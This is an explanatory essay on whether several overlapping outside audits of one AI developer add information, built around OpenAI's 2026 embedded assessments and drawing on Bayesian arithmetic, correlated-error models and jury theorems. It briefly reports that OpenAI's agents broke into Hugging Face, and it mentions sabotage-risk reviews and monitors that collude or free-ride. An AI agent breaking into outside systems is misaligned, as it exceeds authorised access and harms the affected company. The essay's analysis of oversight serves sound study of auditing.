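# Do overlapping independent audits of one AI developer add information?

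## What does it mean for several auditors to examine one AI developer?

In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside organisations at once, each to examine part of its safety work from the inside. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes.

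Developers give several reasons for letting outsiders in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, lists three in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025): outsiders can confirm a safety claim, they bring methods other than the developer's own, and they may have expertise that its staff lack. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI adds protection against "self-confirmation", the habit of finding what one hoped to find. These are reasons to have even one outside auditor. OpenAI's stated aim in having several, which the trade site ITPro quoted in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, was an ecosystem "with diverse expertise and approaches". Whether readers learn more from four reports than from one depends on what each auditor examines and what it has in common with the others.

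Here, an auditor is any outside body that examines a developer and reports a conclusion. The reader is anyone who relies on that report, such as a regulator, a customer, the developer's board or the public. Two auditors overlap when they examine the same claim about the same developer, whether or not they use the same evidence.

### What an AI audit is

The word "audit" has no settled meaning. People use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for different activities, and this confusion troubles policymakers most, according to *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

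The most careful definition of an audit comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose several dozen contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It covers only frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. An auditor must verify particular statements, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against some standard. Both activities require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing a public chatbot without such access may reveal a good deal, but it isn't auditing in this sense.

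By that measure, almost no AI auditing existed when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues wrote that what they were defining did not yet exist, though they also counted METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first audits of the weakest grade. The looser sense of "audit", an outside examination that ends in a reported conclusion, better fits what these organisations do.

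An audit can examine a model, as when METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute tests one for dangerous capabilities. It can examine a safeguard, as when outside testers try to get forbidden requests past the filters that should stop them. It can examine the company's written argument that a risk is low, which engineers call a safety case. METR's review for Anthropic was roughly of this kind and concerned the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. An audit can also examine an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They spent six days on site over three visits, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

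Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assess the company as a whole rather than any one of these pieces. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about the thing it examined but the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the developer. For example, a flagship model may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. The developer may also change a filter or add a tool after the test, so that the tested system is no longer the one in use. Components that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. A company can also defend its public service well but poorly protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without the safeguards). Adding auditors does not solve this by itself. If each examines one piece and nobody combines the results, the reader has more findings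 but still no assessment of the whole company.

The paper proposes that the audit report include the audit's scope (including what the auditor left out and why), the level of assurance, the conclusions with their reasoning and any reservations, recommendations, and enough documentation for another auditor with the same access to retrace the main steps. The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and outsiders would get a summary.

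Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under his first name on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" (without meaning it as an insult) for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they omit. Readers cannot check the reasoning in such a report. Only a second auditor with similar access could check it, which is probably the best reason to want one.

### Levels of assurance

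Audits vary enormously in depth, but a reader who sees two reports called audits might assume they are equally thorough. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical length | Who audits | What can still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
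| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A lead auditor, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | Faults in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors under a lead | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently selected teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

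The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1, it has access to several versions of a model and a limited set of internal documents, and largely accepts what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on direct evidence, rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, interviewing staff across departments and checking that the model it examined is the one in use. At AAL-3, it can inspect every system and decision. At AAL-4, it assumes the developer is trying to cheat and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties.

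The reason for having more than one auditor also changes as the level rises. AAL-2 uses several organisations because no single one knows enough about, say, both biology and computer security. At AAL-3, the guarantee depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent, which is easier to assume when there are more auditors. The authors ask for deliberate overlap only at AAL-4, with verification by several teams that have "no shared dependencies", so that they don't share a blind spot or a compromised tool. In January 2026, they judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

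### Five arrangements with one name

"Multiple audits" can mean at least five things, and a second auditor can find out something different under each.

1. Repeating the same test: two auditors each run one set of hacking tasks on one version of a model.
2. Rereading the same evidence: two auditors each read the same safety case and judge whether its conclusion follows.
3. Using different evidence on the same claim: one auditor puts a model in staged situations where it could deceive its developer, and another looks for signs of deception in its internal computations.
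4. Dividing the claims so that nothing overlaps: one auditor tests whether thieves could steal a model, and another whether the model can help to make a biological weapon.
5. Reviewing another auditor's work: an oversight body has a fresh auditor redo a finished AI audit with equivalent access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

Repeating a test can expose a wrong setting, a scoring mistake or a fluke, but not a flaw in the test itself, because the second auditor uses the same test. Rereading the same evidence can expose a bad inference, but if the developer's logs are incomplete, both auditors are missing the same information. Using different evidence to check the same claim has the best chance of catching an error in the method itself, though when the two auditors disagree, it may be unclear whether one of them is wrong or they measured slightly different things. Dividing the claims among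 auditors gives coverage but no check, so if the auditor who looked at theft made a mistake, the report on biological weapons won't reveal it. Expertise is one reason to divide the claims, and confidentiality can be another. Brundage and colleagues mention audit compartmentalisation, where each auditor sees only its own part of the operation, as one way to protect a company's secrets.

It is easy to mistake a review of the developer's work for a review of another auditor's work. In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce examines the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Transluce as the one who "watches the watchers", but the watchers here are OpenAI's employees. This is a valuable outside look at the developer's work, but it doesn't make any other auditor's report more reliable. METR's reading of Anthropic's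 risk report was also a review of the developer.

Buck also distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. An auditor generates facts by, for example, attacking a company's network to test its security, and analyses evidence by weighing such facts, most of them supplied by the company, to judge the overall risk. Buck thinks the skills are different enough that one organisation need not do both, and he complains that papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two. His complaint seems fair for overlapping audits. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter in the period of greatest risk. If he is right, several auditors could each write a thoughtful analysis that relies on the same facts from the company.

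### Principal, monitor, agent

The standard economic description of supervision has three roles. A principal wants something done well. An agent does it and knows better than the principal how well it was done. A monitor inspects the agent's work, detects a fault with some probability less than one, and reports to the principal, who rewards or punishes the agent based on the report. In an AI audit, the principal is the reader of the audit report, the agent is the developer, and the monitor is the auditor.

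In these models, the monitor has interests too. Checking carefully takes effort, and a monitor who expects somebody else to catch a fault may check less carefully (free-riding). The agent may also offer the monitor something in exchange for a more favorable report (collusion). A second monitor lets the principal compare two reports, but also adds another party who might slack off or collude with the agent.

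The fit with AI is imperfect. In the simplest versions, the principal picks the monitor and decides what it may see, but in the OpenAI pilot the developer does much of this. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. There is also more than one principal. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's findings unredacted, while the public will get a version that omits anything about models OpenAI uses only internally. So one reader can learn from an audit that gives another almost no new information.

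### Independent of whom?

Nearly all the public argument about auditors' independence concerns their independence from the developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions OpenAI may request. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI the final say over so much of what the auditors examine. Most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend also concern independence from the developer. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, that fees not depend on findings, and that people who move between developer and auditor wait out a cooling-off period.

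Auditors who are independent of the developer may not be independent of each other. Four organisations that take no money from a developer could still make the same mistakes because they use the same public test set, work from the same exported logs, or hire from the same few research groups. Shared hiring is a current concern because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, the field has few technical experts. None of these overlaps involves bad faith, and a conflict-of-interest register would not show them.

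The two kinds of independence are partly linked. If two auditors use different methods but both need the developer's goodwill to get access next year, they share a reason to be lenient, and their reports may err in the same direction. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warned that auditors who depend on a handful of large developers for income will be tempted to please them.

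Brundage and colleagues want standardised criteria and suggest, as one measure of quality, how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also want auditors to use a plurality of methods. Both are sensible, but auditors who work through the same checklist may agree only because they all missed a problem it doesn't cover.

### More eyes, or fewer pairs of hands?

The case for overlapping audits comes from safety engineering, where designers put several barriers between a fault and a disaster because any one of them may fail, an approach they call defence in depth. Apollo Research applied this idea to AI in 2023, three years before OpenAI gave it access. It argued that overlapping audits are more likely to catch a risk before it does harm, because one auditor may catch a fault that another misses. Apollo considers it important for safety that several actors do the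 same auditing tasks at the same time, but adds that their methods should be "uncorrelated".

One objection to overlapping audits is that good auditors are scarce, so checking one claim twice means leaving another unchecked. Apollo itself shared some of this concern, and in the same essay it wanted auditing organisations to specialise, with cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies handling security. The other objection is that overlap weakens responsibility. Brundage and colleagues list "accountability dilution" among the problems of audits that several organisations carry out together, and they propose a lead auditor who answers for the whole audit. However, they are writing about teams that divide up one audit, and two complete, separate audits would not necessarily have the same problem. Apollo's version of the objection concerns the developer, who may do less safety work in the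 belief that the auditors will catch whatever it misses.

In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the three investigators had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Three more people could have rechecked the same records for anything the first three and their agents had missed, or they could have read records that no human had read. Rechecking would have been the better use of their time only if the new investigators would not have missed the same things.

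## When does a second report tell us more than the first?

A second report is useful only if it could change what a reader believes after reading the first. Suppose one auditor has reported that a developer's safeguards are sound. A second auditor's report, however careful, is useless to a reader whose view of the safeguards would stay the same whatever it contained.

To put this formally, let F mean that a serious fault is present, and let r1 and r2 be the two reports. The second report is informative only if P(F | r1, r2) differs from P(F | r1) for at least one r2 that might occur. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where the difference comes from:

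odds of F after both reports = prior odds × [P(r1 | F) / P(r1 | no F)] × [P(r2 | F, r1) / P(r2 | no F, r1)]

(The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.) The last bracket is everything the second report adds. If, given the first report, the second auditor was just as likely to write r2 with a fault present as without one, the bracket equals 1 and the reader learns nothing from the second report.

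The calculation is easiest under conditional independence, which means that once the true state is known, one auditor's report doesn't help predict the other's. Then r1 drops out of the last bracket. Two good auditors of one developer will mostly agree even if their reports are conditionally independent, because both are mostly right.

### One clean report, then two

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of developers have a serious fault, and that an auditor detects the fault in 70% of those developers and wrongly reports one in 10% of the rest.

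Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 developers have the fault. An auditor gives clean reports to 300 of the faulty ones and to 8,100 of the 9,000 sound ones. Of the 8,400 developers with a clean report, 300 have the fault, so one clean report cuts the reader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.6%.

A second auditor that is equally good and conditionally independent of the first misses 30% of the 300 faults the first auditor missed, leaving 90. It clears 90% of the 8,100 sound developers, leaving 7,290. The chance of a fault after two clean reports is therefore 90 / 7,380, or 1.2%.

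A second auditor helps less if it tends to err in the same cases as the first. When each misses a fault with probability m and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, about twice the figure for independent auditors. If each clears a sound developer with probability 0.9, the same formula with 0.9 in place of m gives the chance that both do, which is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. Of 1,000 faulty developers and 9,000 sound ones, 195 faulty and 7,695 sound developers would then receive two clean reports. The chance of a fault after two clean reports is therefore 2.5%, down from 3.6% after one. This reduction is less than half of what an independent second auditor would achieve. If the second auditor merely copies the first, the chance stays at 3.6%.

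### When the reports disagree

Suppose instead that the first auditor gives a clean report and the second raises an alarm. If the auditors are independent, this happens for 210 of the 1,000 faulty developers (0.3 × 0.7) and 810 of the 9,000 sound ones (0.9 × 0.1). The chance of a fault is then 210 / 1,020, or 20.6%, about twice the 10% chance before either audit. The two reports don't cancel out because these auditors miss real faults more often than they raise false alarms, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by seven, while a clean report only divides them by three.

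| Second auditor | Both clean | One clean, one alarm | Both alarm | How often the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 1.2% | 20.6% | 84.5% | 20.4% |
| Error correlation 0.5 | 2.5% | 20.6% | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Copies the first | 3.6% | cannot happen | 43.8% | never |

*Illustration: the chance of a serious fault after each pair of reports.*

In the middle column, a disagreement implies the same chance of a fault whether or not the auditors' errors are correlated, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of disagreements among both faulty and sound developers. This result holds only if the correlation is equal in both groups. The chance of a fault is only 11.5% if the auditors tend to miss the same faults but raise false alarms independently, and 34% if they tend to raise the same false alarms but miss faults independently. A reader therefore has to know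 which kind of error the auditors share, and can't tell that from a single correlation figure.

The last column matters most to a reader with a decision to make. Suppose a regulator blocks a release when the chance of a serious fault exceeds 5%. After one clean report (3.6%), it would allow the release. A second clean report would reassure the regulator further, but only an alarm could change the decision, so the practical value of a second audit lies in the chance of an alarm. After a clean first report, that chance is 12% if the auditors are independent, 6% if their errors correlate at 0.5, and zero if the second auditor copies the first.

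Course notes from Duke University (2025) point out that an extra signal can never have negative value, because the reader can ignore it. This holds if the reader knows how the reports relate. A reader who treats two correlated clean reports as independent will believe 1.2% when the right figure is 2.5%, and may be worse off than with one report. The arithmetic also assumes that the reader sees every report, whatever its conclusion, but a developer able to suppress reports can prevent that.

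### Holmstrom's informativeness principle

Economists arrived at the same test by asking how to pay someone whose effort you cannot see. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), an agent chooses an effort a, which together with luck produces a payoff x. The principal sees x but not a, and so can base the agent's pay only on x. This is wasteful because the agent dislikes risk and the pay depends partly on luck. Suppose both parties can also observe a further signal y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom asked when a contract that uses y can make both better off.

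His answer is that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative". The signal is uninformative when the joint probability of x and y, for every level of effort, splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, and h doesn't contain y, so once we know x, y tells us nothing more about effort. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for the pair, meaning that it keeps all the information about effort that x and y contain. Holmstrom extends the condition to a principal who already has one signal, y1, and is considering another, y2. The new signal is worthless exactly when x and y1 together are sufficient for all three. In the running example, a second auditor who copies the first adds no information, but one whose errors are correlated with the first's does.

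The surprising half of the result is that noise doesn't stop a signal from being useful. A very unreliable signal adds risk to the agent's pay, but the principal can make only a very small part of the pay depend on it. If that part is small enough, the added risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. According to Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, economists believe this to be the most robust result in the study of moral hazard (the problem of hidden actions).

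A signal can also be valuable because it changes the meaning of another one. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine may break down because of a part he maintains or one he can't control. If his employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Similarly, an auditor who discovers that an earlier auditor tested an outdated version of a model gives readers reason to trust the earlier clean report much less, even without testing anything.

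The principle establishes that an informative signal has some value "if costlessly obtained". Holmstrom is explicit that it doesn't establish how much, so it can't settle whether a second audit is worth its cost. He also warns that if the principal can use only certain simple contracts, an informative signal may not improve any of them. Similarly, the regulator above can only allow or block a release, so a report that moves its estimate from 3.6% to 3% may not improve its decision.

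The other difference is that Holmstrom's principal uses the signal to motivate the agent rather than to find something out. The principal knows the contract, so it can already work out how hard a rational agent will try, and tying pay to the signal gives the agent a reason to try harder. In the running example, the reader wants to know whether the fault is there. A second audit could be valuable in Holmstrom's sense, by making developers more careful, even if its result never surprised anyone.

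### How many independent auditors are four auditors worth?

Auditors sometimes report a number rather than a verdict, such as an estimate of how often attackers get past a filter. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number expresses how much correlation reduces the information in such reports.

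The derivation is short when the auditors are equally accurate and equally correlated. Let each of n auditors report the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The reader averages the n estimates. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

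The average of k fully independent estimates would have variance σ² / k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, four auditors count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent auditors, and ten count as 1.8. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many auditors the reader hires. At ρ = 0.1, four auditors count as 3.1 and the ceiling is 10. The ceiling exists because we can split each error into a part that all the auditors share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the auditor's own. Averaging shrinks the auditors' own parts towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

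The formula assumes that all auditors are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, and that the reader knows ρ. It also assumes that the errors are jointly normal (they follow the bell curve together), which Clemen and Winkler consider a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. Finally, it assumes that no auditor is biased. If all four underestimate a risk by the same fixed amount, that shared error doesn't affect ρ, and averaging their estimates won't remove it.

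Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to verdicts of "clean" or "fault", but it gives a fair approximation in the running example. For two auditors at ρ = 0.5, it gives an effective number of 1.33. Two clean reports from these auditors shift the log odds as much as 1.35 independent clean reports would, and two fault reports shift them as much as 1.22 independent fault reports would.

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), collect correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They take this to suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. If ρ were 0.8, four experts would count as only 1.2 independent experts. But these are correlations between the experts' opinions, whereas ρ in the formula is the correlation between their errors. Experts who are all nearly right also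 have highly correlated opinions, so the published figures probably make the experts look more redundant than they are.

Broomell and Budescu also report a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that seems more useful for choosing auditors. Adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding those with the best individual records. In the running example, if the second auditor detects only 50% of faults instead of 70%, but is conditionally independent of the first, two clean reports leave a 2.0% chance of a fault, compared with 2.5% for the more skilled auditor with correlated errors.

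Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine AI models from seven model families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Five judges were worth 90% as much as nine. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would raise the figure for nine judges to 3.5, which is above the limit for adding similar judges. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped. Some of the errors may not be real mistakes, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Still, the study is relevant to auditors who use AI models to read large amounts of evidence,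 as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated votes

The best-known argument for asking many people dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that each juror has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that jurors judge independently of each other. Under these assumptions, larger juries are more reliable than smaller ones, and the chance that the jury is right approaches certainty as it grows. For example, if each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of five 84%.

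Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that two assumptions cannot plausibly both hold: that jurors' votes are independent, and that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Jurors see the same witnesses and documents, so misleading evidence tends to make them go wrong together, and their votes aren't independent. Independence might be restored by considering only cases with the same evidence and circumstances, so that the only remaining differences come from the jurors themselves. But then the second assumption fails. If an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security camera, for example, jurors in cases like that one are usually wrong, and a bigger jury is more likely to convict.

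They therefore replace the assumption of competence with a weaker one. Jurors may be worse than chance on some problems, as long as they beat chance by any given margin more often than they fall short of it by the same margin. Larger juries are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty. Suppose jurors are right 75% of the time in nine cases out of ten, where the evidence points the right way, and 25% of the time in the tenth, where it is misleading. On average, each juror is still right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right 77.5% of the time and a majority of five 82%, close to Condorcet's figures. But a jury of a million is right only 90% of the time, because it gets every misleading case wrong.

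In a 1992 article on correlated votes, the political scientist Krishna Ladha considered free speech as a way to keep the correlations low. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that a later theorem of his, which treats jurors as interchangeable rather than independent, no longer implies that large juries are infallible. Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size, and helps only beyond that size.

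Most of this carries over to auditors, but majority voting should not. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that with independent votes, a simple majority is the best rule when the voters are equally competent and the two options are symmetric. In a safety audit the options aren't symmetric, because a fault may be much harder to recognise than its absence. Suppose each of three independent auditors would detect a certain kind of fault only 30% of the time. A majority of them would detect it only 22% of the time, which is worse than one auditor alone. Majority voting also discards useful information. If each auditor has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no fault, and the prior probability of a fault is 10%, a single alarm among the three should raise the reader's estimate to about 17%, even though the majority verdict is "clean".

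### What agreement is worth

Two clean reports are reassuring only to the extent that the auditors would have reported a fault if there had been one. An auditor might give a clean report nine times out of ten whether or not there is a fault, perhaps because its tests can't detect this kind of fault. If the chance of a fault was 10% before the audits, clean reports from two such auditors would leave it at 10%, even if the auditors were independent of each other. A reader who believed each auditor detected 70% of faults would put it at 1.2%.

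In a more realistic case, the auditors can find most faults but share a method that misses some kinds entirely. Suppose the fault is invisible to this method in 200 of the running example's 1,000 faulty developers. The auditors report "clean" for these 90% of the time, as they would for a sound developer. In the other 800 they detect the fault 85% of the time, which keeps the overall detection rate at 70%. After one clean report the chance of a fault is 3.6%, as before. After two it is 2.4%, and after three 2.2%. Further clean reports from auditors using the same method would leave it at about 2.2%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the method cannot detect. Three fully independent clean reports would have brought the chance down to 0.4%.

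In Kohli's panel, all nine AI judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of those unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. In fact 9.1% were, so assuming independence would have understated the risk of error by a factor of several hundred. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, since the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

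For the same reason, a high rate of agreement is an unreliable sign of audit quality. In the running example, the correlated auditors agree 90% of the time and the independent ones 80%, but the correlated pair is less informative. Distinguishing shared skill from shared mistakes requires cases where the right answer is known, such as deliberately planted faults.

### Why evidence combines better than verdicts

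A reader who sees only the auditors' verdicts has to guess how those verdicts relate to each other. If the auditors also publish their methods and evidence, the reader can avoid much of that guessing.

Suppose two auditors each try 100 attacks on a safeguard and none succeeds. If the attacks are a fair sample of what a real attacker would try, 100 failures let the reader say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such attacks would work. If the second auditor used 100 different attacks, there are 200 failures and the limit falls to about 1.5%. If both ran the same 100 attacks from a public collection, the limit stays at about 3%. If they had 60 attacks in common, they tried 140 different ones and the limit is about 2.1%. The auditors' verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the reader needs the lists of attacks to know which limit is right. *Combining Overlapping Information*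 treats the general problem of a decision maker whose experts are not independent because they share information. In this example, a reader who has the lists can account for the overlap by counting each attack once.

A verdict can also leave out worrying evidence that wasn't strong enough to change it. Suppose each auditor finds a different sign of a fault, four times as likely if there is a fault as if there isn't. Starting from 10%, each auditor arrives at a 31% chance of a fault. If they report a fault only when it is more likely than not, both reports will be clean, and a reader who sees only the verdicts will lower their estimate. If that reader instead saw both pieces of evidence, and had reason to think them independent, they would multiply the odds by four twice and arrive at 64%.

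Dietrich and Spiekermann think voters can deliberate without losing their independence, contrary to a worry raised in older discussions of jury theorems. They argue that once voters have shared what they know, the shared evidence becomes part of the problem in front of them, and better-informed voters are more often right. The same reasoning may apply to auditors who exchange evidence before they report. I would add that the order matters to the reader, so it seems sensible for each auditor to record its own finding before it hears the other's.

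 The record then shows whether two auditors found the same thing separately or one persuaded the other.

Published evidence is most useful when the reports disagree. When the auditors published only their verdicts, one clean report and one alarm left a 20.6% chance of a fault, largely because the alarm might have been false. If the auditor who raised the alarm also publishes the exact steps that produced the failure, and this cuts the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1%, the chance of a fault rises to 72%. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the steps. If the failure recurs, the other auditor's clean report shows only that its tests missed the fault.

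## How independent are separate auditors' errors?

We assumed an error correlation of 0.5 in the running example. To find a realistic figure, we need to know why two auditors would make the same mistake. One might copy the other to protect its reputation. Errors can also be correlated even if the auditors never speak, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. The technique works best if the versions fail independently, because then two of them would rarely fail on the same input.

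### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even complete isolation doesn't make failures independent. They imagine a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the share whose programs would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

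P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to auditing. Here θ(i) is the chance that someone using a given method misses fault i.

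Suppose a developer's faults are equally likely to be easy or hard, and an auditor misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The auditor then misses 30% of faults overall, as in the running example. Two such auditors working separately both miss 1% of easy faults and 25% of hard ones, or 13% of all faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9%. The correlation between their errors is the variance of θ, the miss rate for a given fault, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average miss rate. Here that is 0.04 / 0.21, or 0.19.

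The auditors' misses are correlated because one miss is evidence about which kind of fault is present. If the first auditor misses a fault, the chance that it is of the hard kind rises from 50% to 83%, and the second auditor will miss it 43% of the time. The misses are independent once we know the kind of fault, but a reader with two clean reports doesn't know which kind might be present and so can't treat them as independent.

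A correlation of 0.5 would require much more variation than this. With an average miss rate of 30%, there would have to be some faults that about two-thirds of auditors miss. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, because the chance of failing together differs from one input to the next.

### Auditors who find different things hard

In that model both programmers come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the formula becomes

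P(both miss) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method B has the opposite strengths to method A in the example above:

| Auditors | Miss fault 1 | Miss fault 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, method A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| One auditor, method B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
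| Both auditors, method A twice | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| Both auditors, one of each method | 5% | 5% | 5% |

*Illustration: independent errors would give 9% for either pair.*

Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on data from an experiment with railway signalling software. Computer science students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. Then 27 checkers and 36 testers looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. One fault in the second program was missed by 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

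From these rates, the researchers calculated that two checkers would both miss 25.3% of the second program's faults, two testers 32.9%, and a checker and a tester 17.9%. The mixed pair would have missed 21.7% if their errors were independent, so the errors were negatively correlated. In the first program the correlation was slightly positive. The mixed pair would miss 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% if their errors were independent, but still less than two checkers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%). Each program had only eight faults, and the researchers calculated the results for pairs from individual miss rates rather than observing pairs at work.

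They also proved that if two audits by method A are exactly as good as two by method B, one audit by each method is better than either pair. But if A is much better than B, two audits by A may be better than one of each. They thought negative correlation was unlikely in practice between separately written programs, but more plausible between methods of finding faults.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

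The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

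Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with a carefully checked reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

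About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults the researchers examined all occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one class or one teacher. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers.

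The extra versions still helped, even though their failures were correlated. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that vote.

### The dispute over the experiment

That paper was a response to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual version of N-version programming rather than the method itself. They objected that the experiment's programmers were students writing small programs for a class without a prescribed development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In his own group's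 experiment with six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

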